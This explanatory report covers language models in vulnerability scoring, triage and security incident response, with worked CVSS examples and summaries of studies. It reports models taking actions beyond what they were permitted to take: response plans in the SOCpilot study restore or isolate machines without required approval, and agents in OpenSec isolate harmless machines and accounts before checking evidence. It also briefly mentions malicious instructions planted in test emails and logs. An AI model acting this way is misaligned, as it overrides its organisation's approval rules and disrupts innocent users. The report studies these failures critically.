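The administrator then applies the new file to a test cluster, logs in as a customer, uploads a picture, places an order and starts the month-end accounts by hand. Trying to change one of the program's files from inside the container is also a useful test of the protection, and the attempt should now fail.

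Before changing the live shop, the administrator saves the old file. If something breaks, `kubectl rollout undo` brings back the previous version of the program, but it doesn't restore deleted data or reverse changes to network rules. On a single server, a bad setting can lock the administrator out, so it helps to take a snapshot first and keep one remote session open while testing a new login. Hamara and colleagues told their models not to block remote logins and excluded disk partition changes from automatic repair, because a partitioning mistake can leave a machine unable to start.

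## Ranking vulnerabilities by urgency

A carefully configured server can still run flawed software, and administrators can rarely install every update at once, so they have to triage, or decide which flaws to deal with first. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists each one under an identifier called a CVE. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports 28,818 new CVEs in 2023 and 40,009 in 2024.

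Analysts at the US standards body NIST used to help administrators by adding a severity score and a list of affected products to nearly every CVE in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). They can no longer keep up with submissions, which grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritised flaws that attackers have already used and flaws in software that the US government uses or classes as critical (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*). It has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that registered the CVE, which may be the software's maker, has already supplied one.

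Many new flaws therefore reach administrators with only a short description, or a score that no independent analyst has checked. A chatbot can turn a description into a score in seconds, so it is an obvious substitute for the missing analysts.

### What a severity score measures

The usual score for a vulnerability comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. A scorer makes eight judgements about the flaw, and a formula turns them into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

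Suppose a document-sharing site has a flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account read and change other people's files over the internet, but not take the site down. The table shows the CVSS 3.1 weights.

| Judgement | What the scorer decides | Possible weights | This flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 | 0.85 |
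| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 | 0.62 |
| User interaction | Whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Scope | Whether the attack reaches beyond what the flawed component controls | Unchanged or changed (changes the formula) | Unchanged |
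| Confidentiality | How much data the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the calculation for a flaw with unchanged scope:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835
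- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] = 5.177
- Base score = 2.835 + 5.177 = 8.012, which the rules round up to 8.1

The flaw's severity is high but not critical. A description might mention the login only in passing and omit whether the site stays up, so a scorer could easily get either wrong.

| Mistake | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | High |
| Rates availability as high | 8.8 | High |
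| Overlooks the login | 9.1 | Critical |
| Makes both mistakes | 9.8 | Critical |

Overlooking the login is enough to make the flaw critical.

### Why severity is not urgency

The CVSS base score leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw and what a particular company uses the software for. A flaw scored 6.5 that criminals are using against a company's public website is more urgent than one scored 9.8 on a disconnected test machine. FIRST itself warns that CVSS measures severity and shouldn't be used to measure risk, as Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*.

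Attackers exploit only 2% to 7% of vulnerabilities, according to figures in *Prompting the Priorities* by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025). Two public sources help identify these vulnerabilities. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses more than 1,000 kinds of data, including social media activity and the development of new attack tools.

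These sources are the same for everyone, so they can't tell a hospital from a leisure centre. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree from CISA and Carnegie Mellon University, adds the organisation's own situation. An analyst answers four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there credible evidence that they could?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
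- How much control or data would a successful attack give?
- How much would it harm the organisation's work or people's wellbeing?

The tree then gives one of four outcomes. "Track" means leaving the flaw for now, "Track\*" means watching it more closely, "Attend" means taking some action, such as reducing exposure, and "Act" means fixing it immediately. An actively exploited flaw that gives an attacker control of a power plant's systems would normally be rated "Act".

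### Scoring from a short description

Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six models from five families the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked for the eight judgements. GPT-5 did best, matching the published judgements 79% of the time on average. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched them 57% of the time.

| Judgement | GPT-5 | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
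| User interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Privileges required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

GPT-5 was weakest on privileges and availability, the two points in the document-sharing example. It did little better at judging attack complexity from the description than a scorer who wrote "low" every time.

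An average accuracy of 79% also overstates how reliable the score is, because the score depends on all eight judgements. If GPT-5's mistakes were unrelated, it would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws, the product of its eight accuracies. The real share is probably higher, since mistakes tend to cluster on the same vague descriptions.

Asking a second model doesn't help much. All six models got availability wrong for the same 28.7% of the CVEs. When Jafarikhah and colleagues trained programs to combine the six models' answers, average accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.5%. If two chatbots agree that exploiting a flaw doesn't require a login, they may both have made the same guess about something the description leaves out.

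The researchers left CVE identifiers out of the prompts because the models used them to recall published scores. An administrator who includes the identifier of an old flaw may therefore get the right score, but could look it up just as quickly. If the flaw is new, the model has no published score to recall.

### Small models trained for the job

Dixit and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. Training took two and a half hours on a single Apple chip. The model assigned the same severity level as the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) to 69.9% of the vulnerabilities. It matched the NVD on all eight CVSS base metrics, the ratings that determine severity, for 48.8%. It got one metric wrong for another 25.5%, most often the privileges an attacker needs.

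One of these was CVE-2024-0003, whose description mentions a "malicious user" and an administrative service. The NVD's analysts concluded that the attacker needs administrator rights and scored it 7.2. The model classified the attacker as needing no rights and scored the vulnerability 9.8, though its other seven judgements were correct. Dixit and colleagues concede that the model's reading could be defended.

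Mistakes like this made the model rate too many flaws as critical. It labelled 7,568 flaws critical, compared with the NVD's 4,800, and the NVD rated only 48.7% of those 7,568 as critical. The model also recognised only 11.4% of the low-severity flaws. Dixit and colleagues recommend checking any flaw that the model scores at 9.8 before moving it to the front of the queue.

Phi-3.5-mini did very poorly at this task without the extra training. It rated 62.4% of a sample of 2,000 flaws critical, compared with 13.3% in the NVD, and the score it gave matched the one implied by its own eight judgements only 3.4% of the time. A much older method, which learns how words and pairs of words in a description relate to scores, got 67.1% of the severity levels right, less than three percentage points below the trained model. A company that wants to reproduce the NVD's scores may not need a language model.

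A company that writes its own software might want to score a flaw's severity before anyone has written a description of it. In *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026), Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, some of them from the network equipment maker Cisco, asked models to score flaws from fragments of C and C++ code. They wanted models that run on a company's own computers to keep its code private, but tested them on public code because Cisco's data was confidential.

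The paper measured the squared difference between the predicted and true scores, so an error of two points counts as four. The best local model had an average squared error of 4.9, and GPT-4o mini, an older cloud model, had about 3.1. The true scores varied so little that guessing their average every time would have given roughly 3.3. The local models therefore did worse than a constant guess, although the paper calls their performance acceptable. The code fragments had at most 300 characters, which is rarely enough to show whether an attacker can reach the code.

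The paper breaks down three models' errors by severity, and two of those models almost never chose "critical". Models may overrate flaws partly because the descriptions contain alarming words that code doesn't.

### How a report's wording raises the score

Software companies also have to score flaws that outsiders report, often for a reward called a bug bounty. These reports are much longer than CVE descriptions, and reporters usually earn more for severe flaws. In *Narratives Mislead* (2026), Feng, Li and Zhang compared models' scores for 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty site for AI software, with the scores that vendor and reporter had agreed on.

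The researchers tested eight models, all from early 2025 or before. The best combination of model and prompt got 49.6% of the severity levels right, while answering "medium" every time would have got 39.2% right. Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. The researchers looked closely at four reports and found three causes of the errors.

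In one case, models counted possible damage as actual damage. The flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the reporter noted that the attacker could, for instance, plant login keys. The agreed score counted no loss of confidentiality because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable rating chose "high" for confidentiality, reasoning that an attacker who can overwrite files can run commands and then read data. Many engineers would find that sensible, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that CVSS doesn't define where such a chain should stop.

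**Models mistook serious damage for a change of scope.** The CVSS specification uses the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all the computer's system files. The scope is unchanged because the same authority manages both Word and those files. All eight models answered "changed". A current model got it right, but it may have memorized the example.

Models often described a report as incomplete and then raised the score by assuming the worst case for the missing information. Feng and colleagues count this as an error because they think a scorer should mark unknown facts as unknown. But under FIRST's specification, scorers should assume the reasonable worst case across the places where the software might run, so some of these high ratings are defensible.

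Newer models avoid some of these mistakes but not all. Feng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a Python interpreter, the CVSS specification, three of those four reports and one new one, and it calculated every score correctly. The new report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering the password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the observed effects from the reporter's claims and removed the exploit code, the model scored it 4.2.

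None of these studies tested a late-2026 frontier model on a large set of flaws, so these models' error rate is unknown. Companies can't always use them, because a leaked report on an unpatched flaw could help attackers, and some vendors will only give such reports to models they run themselves.

### Decisions about what to fix

Models also exaggerate urgency when they choose an action instead of a score. Al Haddad and colleagues gave four models the records of 384 real vulnerabilities and asked them the four SSVC questions. Each prompt described a power plant, a supermarket or a leisure centre. With twelve prompt styles and three attempts at each, the study made 165,888 queries. A program then applied the decision tree to the answers.

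All four models overstated urgency more often than they understated it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, with about 22,200 of 41,472 outcomes correct (54%) and 11,900 too urgent (29%). The other three gave more outcomes that were too urgent than correct ones. For the power plant, agreement with the reference outcomes was between 0.06 and 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The scale is strict here because most reference outcomes were "Track", so a model could get many right by luck.

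The models were cheap ones from 2024 and January 2025 and are now old, but the pattern across the four questions plausibly holds for newer models too. The best F1 score for exploitation was 0.79, since records often state whether attackers have used a flaw. The best score for harm to the organisation and people was only 0.43.

The low figure is partly due to the scoring. The researchers assigned one level of harm to each organisation, so a flaw in the power plant's staff newsletter counted as "high", just like one in its turbine controls. A model that rated the newsletter flaw lower would have lost points. Neither a person nor a model can judge the harm from one sentence about the type of organisation.

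### Why inflation is worse than random error

A model that added half a point to every score would do little harm, because the order would stay the same. Raising only some scores is more harmful because it can change the order. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, of which 50 are truly critical, and a model labels all 50 critical along with a fifth (190) of the other 950. Only 50 of the 240 flaws labelled critical, about one in five, would be truly critical.

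Now suppose another model wrongly raises the ratings of a tenth of the 950 and wrongly lowers those of a tenth of the 50. The company has time to fix 50 flaws this month and picks them at random from those labelled critical.

| | Only raises scores | Errs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Real criticals labelled critical | 50 | 45 |
| False criticals | 190 | 95 |
| Share of "criticals" that are real | 21% | 32% |
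| Real criticals fixed this month | about 10 | about 16 |
| Real criticals labelled lower | 0 | 5 |

Random errors also shrink when the company asks several times and averages the answers. A shared tendency to exaggerate survives averaging.

The last row is the argument for inflating scores. A critical flaw that a model rates as medium may sit unpatched for months, and one such flaw can be worse than having to check dozens of false alarms. A team that could check all 240 quickly might reasonably prefer the model that only raises scores, but most teams use scores because they can't check everything.

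Real results are less extreme than this example. The small model that Dixit and colleagues trained wrongly rated about 12% of the non-critical flaws as critical. Around half of the flaws it rated critical really were, because critical flaws made up 13% of the set rather than the example's 5%. When critical flaws are rarer, the same rate of inflation makes a larger share of the critical ratings wrong.

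### How much trained people disagree

Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work, asking each to score a few common flaws. The respondents disagreed about the attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for flaws as common as cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. The researchers found that these disagreements had more to do with the judgements themselves than with the respondents' experience.

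Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity level. Each person had been given four flaws, so if all four counted and the changes were independent, about a quarter of the individual ratings changed. How the participants work helps explain this. They said they spend about five minutes on an assessment, and 30% had never read the CVSS documentation. Although 85% called the system inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

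An earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, compared 384 people's scores under an older version of CVSS with the NVD's. In 38% of the ratings, the severity level differed from the NVD's. Dixit and colleagues' small model differed from the NVD on 30%. The lower figure doesn't show that the model is more accurate than people, because the model had learned from tens of thousands of the NVD's own scores and the two studies used different flaws.

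### What "accuracy" means here

In all these studies, a score counts as accurate if it matches the score given by whoever wrote the label. Jafarikhah and colleagues used the scores in the CVE catalogue, Dixit and colleagues used the NVD's, and Feng and colleagues used scores that a vendor and a paid reporter had negotiated. Labels for the same flaw can differ widely. For the flaw that let a user change an email address without a password, Huntr's published score was 8.1 and the NVD's was 3.5, so Claude's first answer of 6.1 was too low by one label and too high by the other. Huntr's and the NVD's scores differed on three of the four reports that Claude scored.

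The CVSS formula is also based on opinion. NIST (2022) evaluated how well it captures the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS, not how well it predicts damage.

Unstable labels limit how well any model can score. If people would change a quarter of the labels on a second scoring, even a perfect scorer might match only about three quarters of them. Dixit and colleagues report 69.9%, which is close to that limit. Some of the model's errors would be cases where the NVD's analysts might have chosen a different label on another day.

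Disagreement among people does not explain the inflation well, though, because noisy labels alone would make models err about equally in both directions. Vendors who pay for reports have a reason to argue scores down, which could explain part of the gap on Huntr. But the NVD has no such reason, and models also score flaws higher than the NVD does.

A better test would have several people score each flaw independently, with reasons, and accept any answer that one of them could defend. For urgency, a test could also check which flaws attackers exploited in the following months, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of severity. Michael Roytman made such a comparison in 2025. According to Dixit and colleagues, the best language models predicted exploitation less well than specialised statistical models and cost far more to run. Roytman helped to create EPSS, so he isn't a neutral judge, but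 forecasts do need fresh data on attacks, which a chatbot won't have unless someone supplies it.

### Dividing the work

A model can usefully pull facts out of a long report. It did best on the judgements that descriptions tend to state outright, such as whether the attack works over a network. An analyst can ask it to give the eight judgements with the exact phrase that supports each, and to write "not stated" where the report has no such phrase. When Feng and colleagues let Claude leave judgements undetermined, it did so for the attack vector and privileges in all three reports on software libraries, where the answer depends on the program that uses the library.

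The analyst should also ask the model to separate what the reporter demonstrated from what they say could happen. Even then, the quoted phrases are only claims made in the text, and someone may have planted a false one. The analyst should compute the score with an ordinary CVSS calculator, which rules out arithmetic errors. They should look up known exploitation and the EPSS forecast in the published lists, because a model's memory of them is out of date within days.

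The model can then draft a summary for the people installing the update, including the affected versions and any workaround. None of these studies measured the quality of such summaries, so the analyst still needs to check the version numbers against the vendor's notice.

Urgency also depends on facts about the company. Suppose the model has correctly given the document-sharing flaw a base score of 8.1. If anyone on the internet can sign up for a free account on the company's site, the login hardly slows an attacker down. CVSS has an optional environmental score that accounts for such circumstances, and an analyst who treats the flaw as needing no privileges would get 9.1, which would be wrong as the base score. If the only accounts belong to twelve accountants on an internal network, the company can probably fix the flaw after a medium-severity one that attackers are already using in its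 internet-facing mail server.

A model with access to a complete inventory could do some of this matching. But inventories go out of date, and a test server connected to the internet last month may be missing. Before accepting a low priority, the analyst should ask whoever runs the system whether it is reachable from outside and who can log in.

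## Responding to a security incident

A flaw left unpatched too long may let an intruder in, and the organisation then has to find out what happened, limit the damage and get back to work. Some mistakes made in the first hour cannot be undone. Larger organisations often have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts can check a chatbot's advice with each other, but the owner of a small firm often has nobody to ask.

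### The steps and their order

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out NIST's current guidance. It has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as deciding who is in charge and keeping backups. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, which involves these steps:

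1. Confirm that an incident has happened and judge how urgent it is.
2. Work out what the intruder did, and save the evidence.
3. Look for signs of the intruder on other machines too.
4. Tell the people who need to know, such as managers, customers, regulators and the police.
5. Contain the incident, which means stopping it from spreading.
6. Eradicate it by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the flaws that the intruder used.
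7. Recover by restoring systems from clean backups and checking that they work.

Teams often carry out several incident-response steps at once. NIST's current guidance leaves out the detailed instructions that were in the 2012 version because they change too often and vary too much between organisations. A chatbot that gives "the NIST steps" in detail is therefore either repeating the old version or filling in the details from elsewhere.

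Advice that gives all the right steps in the wrong order can still do harm. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), written jointly by agencies from five countries, lists common mistakes, including starting to repair a machine before saving its data. Some traces of an attack exist only in the computer's memory, and switching the computer off erases them. Wiping the disk removes most of the rest, so a firm may never learn how the intruder got in and may rebuild the machine with the same weakness.

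Another mistake is to reset passwords too early. An intruder who has stolen one password probably has several, and may even control Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on a Windows network. That control lets them create new accounts or forge the tickets that prove someone has logged in. To end it, administrators have to reset the password of krbtgt, the account that signs the tickets. They have to do this twice, because the account keeps its previous password, and the first change has to reach the whole network before they make the second. If a chatbot mentions only one reset, forged tickets could keep working.

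Hasty action can also alert an intruder, who may then hide their tracks or set off ransomware. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them.

| Action | If it turns out to be a mistake |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting a computer from the network | Reconnect it |
| Locking an account | Unlock it |
| Switching a computer off | The contents of its memory are gone |
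| Wiping a computer | The evidence and any files without a backup are gone |
| Connecting the only backup to an infected network | The malware may encrypt the backup |

### What analysts ask chatbots

The best record of how analysts use language models day to day is *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), a study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. Only 4% asked for a direct verdict such as "is this malicious?", according to CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study. Analysts mostly wanted help reading the evidence and made the decision themselves. GPT-4 is now an old model, and analysts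 may trust newer ones with more.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 security operations centre (SOC) staff at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models, so they may be keener on the models than most of their colleagues.

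The practitioners found models most useful for writing incident reports and summarising news about threats. One had to read the log of a Cisco wireless controller, an unfamiliar device, and gave the model the manual along with the log. Most did not want a model to make the central decisions, such as whether an attack was under way. Several complained that models had no information about their organisation. In one case a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious without the backup schedule.

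A false lead like this wastes an analyst's time, but the staff were more afraid of missed attacks, especially if analysts get used to accepting a model's answers. Most therefore thought a model should err on the side of raising the alarm. That makes sense if a person reviews the alarm, but less so if the model can also act on it, since blocking a business partner or disconnecting a critical server itself does damage.

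The main condition for relying on a model was human review. One analyst's team publishes a response plan only after at least two people have approved it. Many also wanted the model to give its reasons and sources, although one engineer had seen a model give sound reasoning for a wrong answer. Almost all thought that running models on the organisation's own computers protected well against data leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services.

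### Whether a model makes analysts faster

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where analysts could easily check the model's work. Two researchers joined a university's security operations center as analysts for 14 months and built an assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. It can look things up but can't change anything, so a bad run only wastes time. The other analysts, mostly students, could use it during the last four months.

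Analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of the cases, though reusing a report doesn't prove that its conclusion was right. Use grew when the researchers changed the assistant to present evidence as analysts would have by hand, with screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per case. That estimate compares measured times with the analysts' recollection of how long the work used to take, and the people who saved the most time were also the most likely to keep using the tool.

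Controlled trials are better evidence about speed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* summarises a randomised trial by Microsoft with 149 novices, in which those with the company's assistant were 25.9% faster and also more accurate. Microsoft sells the assistant, and the participants knew whether they had it. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a trial in which analysts worked 22% to 26% faster overall, but experts were about 26% slower on a response task. Experts may already know what to do, so reading and checking a model's suggestions may only add work. This could matter a lot in serious incidents, which usually go to the most experienced people.

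### Plans that break the organisation's rules

A response plan can be technically sensible and still break an organisation's rules, for example by restoring a server without the required approval. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for a response plan for each of 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC. The models could choose from five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outside address, or restore a machine.

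The SOC's policy had four rules. It required isolating any machine that showed a particular sign of remote control, collecting evidence before restoring a machine, getting approval to isolate a machine, and getting approval to restore one. Each model planned every response twice, once with the rules in the prompt and once without.

| Author of the plans | Broke a rule, without the rules in the prompt | Broke a rule, with the rules in the prompt |
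|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| The SOC's analysts | 0% | not applicable |

Giving Claude the rules made it break them far more often. The researchers don't know why, but rules about restoring machines may have introduced the idea of restoring them.

Barbieri and colleagues then ran every plan through a checker, a program that applies the rules the same way each time. If a plan consisted only of "restore the machine", the checker would insert "collect evidence" before it, then delete the restore step because nobody had approved it. The checker removed 466 unapproved actions from the 800 plans, 431 of them restores and 35 isolations. The plans still contained as many of the analysts' actions as before.

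The paper concludes that an organisation must check the plan itself for compliance and can't assume the plan complies because the rules were in the prompt. Claude's results strongly support this, since a company that had only added its policy to the prompt would have made things worse without noticing.

The comparison with the analysts is much weaker. The analysts' plans came from records of tasks they had carried out, and none of these counted as restoring a machine, so the analysts couldn't break the rule on restores. The researchers also had no approval records for the analysts' isolations and treated the isolations as approved. The models couldn't write "ask for approval, then restore", so suggesting a restore was enough to break a rule. A supervisor reading such a plan could have approved or refused it.

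The checker removed nothing the analysts had done, which is unsurprising for the same reason. The analysts had restored no machines, and the checker removed 35 isolations, the same number that the models had proposed and the analysts had not carried out. The checker can also be set to hold an unapproved action for a person to decide, which is probably more useful because most infected machines need restoring eventually.

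The models' plans broke only the two approval rules. Encouragingly, none restored a machine before collecting evidence, but we can infer little from this test about longer plans, which have more steps to get out of order. A checker catches only errors that its rules cover, so it missed the 515 administrator password resets that the analysts had made and the models left out.

### Finding the threat and acting on too little

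Models are fairly good at noticing attacks. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test with 794 simulated cases, an automated agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, the latter within the 70% to 80% range reported for human analysts. But it found only 41.9% of the important facts missing from the original alert, which a responder needs to decide which machines to isolate. Some failures occur when a system retrieves logs, before the model analyses them. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), a system analysed a malware incident in one or two minutes, but some of its searches failed because they missed the relevant logs or returned too much data to process.

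*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how models behave when they can act on an incident. In each simulated incident, an attacker sent a phishing email, used a stolen password, moved to other machines and tried to steal data. The model had up to 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and report. Barnes tested four models, all from late 2025, on 40 incidents each.

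| Model | Runs in which it took containment action | Runs with at least one wrong action | Share of its active runs with a wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also took roughly four wrong actions against harmless machines, accounts or domains for every ten right ones. Barnes calls Claude partly calibrated because it waited longest and had the fewest runs with a mistake. But the fourth column, which divides the third by the second, suggests that Claude's advantage came mostly from acting less often, since it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek when it did act. Claude contained nothing in 15 of its 40 runs, and the scoring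 did not penalize letting the attacker carry on.

The test covered one type of attack and had no human analysts for comparison. Barnes also hid malicious instructions in some of the emails and logs, which is a separate danger. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Even so, no model looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before more than 54% of its containment actions. A person using a chatbot can ask for that evidence before following each suggestion.

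Researchers have also tried to stop models from proposing steps that don't work. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), a small model suggests several possible next steps, predicts what each would achieve and picks the one least likely to be a hallucination. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), the program can also hold back all the suggestions if they don't fit the system's constraints or the predicted results. It then gets outside feedback, for example by trying the suggestions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Hammar and colleagues prove that the threshold for holding back suggestions controls the risk of hallucination.

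Without outside feedback, checking a model's advice against its own prediction of the outcome can miss errors. If the advice rests on the mistaken assumption that a password reset will lock the intruder out, the prediction will rest on the same assumption, and the check won't catch the error. Trying the reset on a simulated network could reveal it, but few small firms have such a network.

### Judging an incident report

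During or after an incident, someone has to explain it to managers, insurers and customers. Staff in the interviews liked having a model write these explanations, but a fluent report can leave out something important. Banstola and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model were easier to read and could take less effort.

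For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations and drew up 11 criteria for a good report. Readers wanted a report to state plainly whether the attack is real, how urgent it is and why. They also wanted the next actions in order of priority, the effect on the business, and a clear link between the evidence and the conclusion. A report should also state what the analysts did not examine. One practitioner complained that reports often list only the addresses that communicated, so the reader has to find out what those systems are for.

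Okada and colleagues turned the criteria into a checklist and built MESSALA, a system in which a language model uses the checklist to score reports and suggest improvements. Its scores matched the judgement of experienced staff more closely than scores from existing automatic methods did. The standard it aims for is rather uncertain, because a practitioner and one of the researchers, applying the checklist to ten real reports, agreed on whether a report met an item only a little over 60% of the time.

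MESSALA also evaluates only the report. It can detect that a claim has no evidence, but it might give a good score to a report that cites an invented log entry. Someone with access to the logs should therefore look up the entries behind the main conclusion. If a model drafted the report, comparing its list of affected machines with the original alerts also helps, since a missing machine is easy to overlook in well-written text.

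### A ransomware attack on a small firm

Suppose a surveying firm has twelve employees and an office manager who looks after the computers. One morning, files on the shared drive won't open, their names have strange endings, and a note demands payment. The manager asks a chatbot what to do. This invented answer is the kind of plan a model might plausibly give:

1. Disconnect the infected computers from the network.
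2. Change all passwords immediately.
3. Wipe the infected computers and reinstall Windows.
4. Connect the backup drive and restore the files.
5. Report the attack to the police and install better antivirus software.

The first step is right. Step 4 is the most dangerous because nobody has checked that the intruder is gone. Malware still running on a laptop that looks fine may encrypt the backup as soon as someone connects it. CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* warns that ransomware can be a sign of an earlier break-in and advises responders to look for the malware that let the ransomware in before they rebuild from backups.

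Step 3 is the other dangerous error because wiping the computers destroys the encrypted files and the evidence of how the attacker got in. Those files may be the only copies left if the backup turns out to be incomplete, and researchers sometimes find a way to decrypt files without paying. CISA advises copying the disks and memory of some affected machines. A firm that can't do this can leave the computers switched on but disconnected from the network until someone arrives who can. If it has to get back to work sooner, it can put new disks in the computers and keep the old ones.

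Changing passwords now is less harmful because the firm can change them again later. But if employees type the new passwords on infected computers, the intruder may get those too. CISA puts password resets after cleaning and rebuilding. Before that, it suggests disabling outside routes into the network, such as remote access servers.

A good answer would start with two steps that are safe whatever the facts turn out to be: take the affected computers off the network, including Wi-Fi, and disconnect the backup drive. If several computers are affected, the manager should disconnect the whole office at the network switch. Switching computers off is the fallback if there is no way to disconnect them. The answer should then ask:

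- Are you writing this on an office computer? The intruder may be watching, so use a phone on mobile data and call colleagues instead of emailing them.
- Which computers show the problem, and are files still changing?
- Do you have a backup that was disconnected before the attack, and has anyone ever restored files from it?
- Can anyone log in from outside, such as employees at home or an IT contractor?
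- Does anything urgent depend on these systems, such as payroll or safety equipment?
- Do you have cyber insurance, and do the files contain personal data?

The insurer may provide specialists, and if personal data is involved, the firm may have to notify a regulator by a deadline. The chatbot should discuss rebuilding only after the manager has answered its questions. It may still be the best help available at seven in the morning, but the manager should use it to find someone who can come and look.

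### When to act before the facts are in

Two analysts in the interviews disagreed about letting models carry out responses. One thought automated action was too risky, while the other thought delay was worse because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Each may be right for some machines.

Suppose a computer has probability p of being infected. Isolating it now prevents a loss L if it is infected and costs C in lost work if it isn't. Isolation is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p is above C / (C + L). If an idle laptop costs the firm $200 and a spreading infection would cost $20,000, isolating the laptop is worthwhile at any probability above about 1%. If the machine runs the firm's online shop and an unnecessary shutdown would cost $10,000, the threshold is 33%, and checking for a few minutes first may be worthwhile. In a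 ransomware attack, L grows as more files are encrypted, so the threshold falls while people investigate.

The over-eager models in OpenSec would do little harm if they only isolated laptops. A chatbot's suggestion within a minute to unplug a laptop may be better than an expert's precise instructions three hours later. This doesn't apply to wiping disks or restoring backups, because doing them an hour sooner helps little and they may be impossible to reverse.

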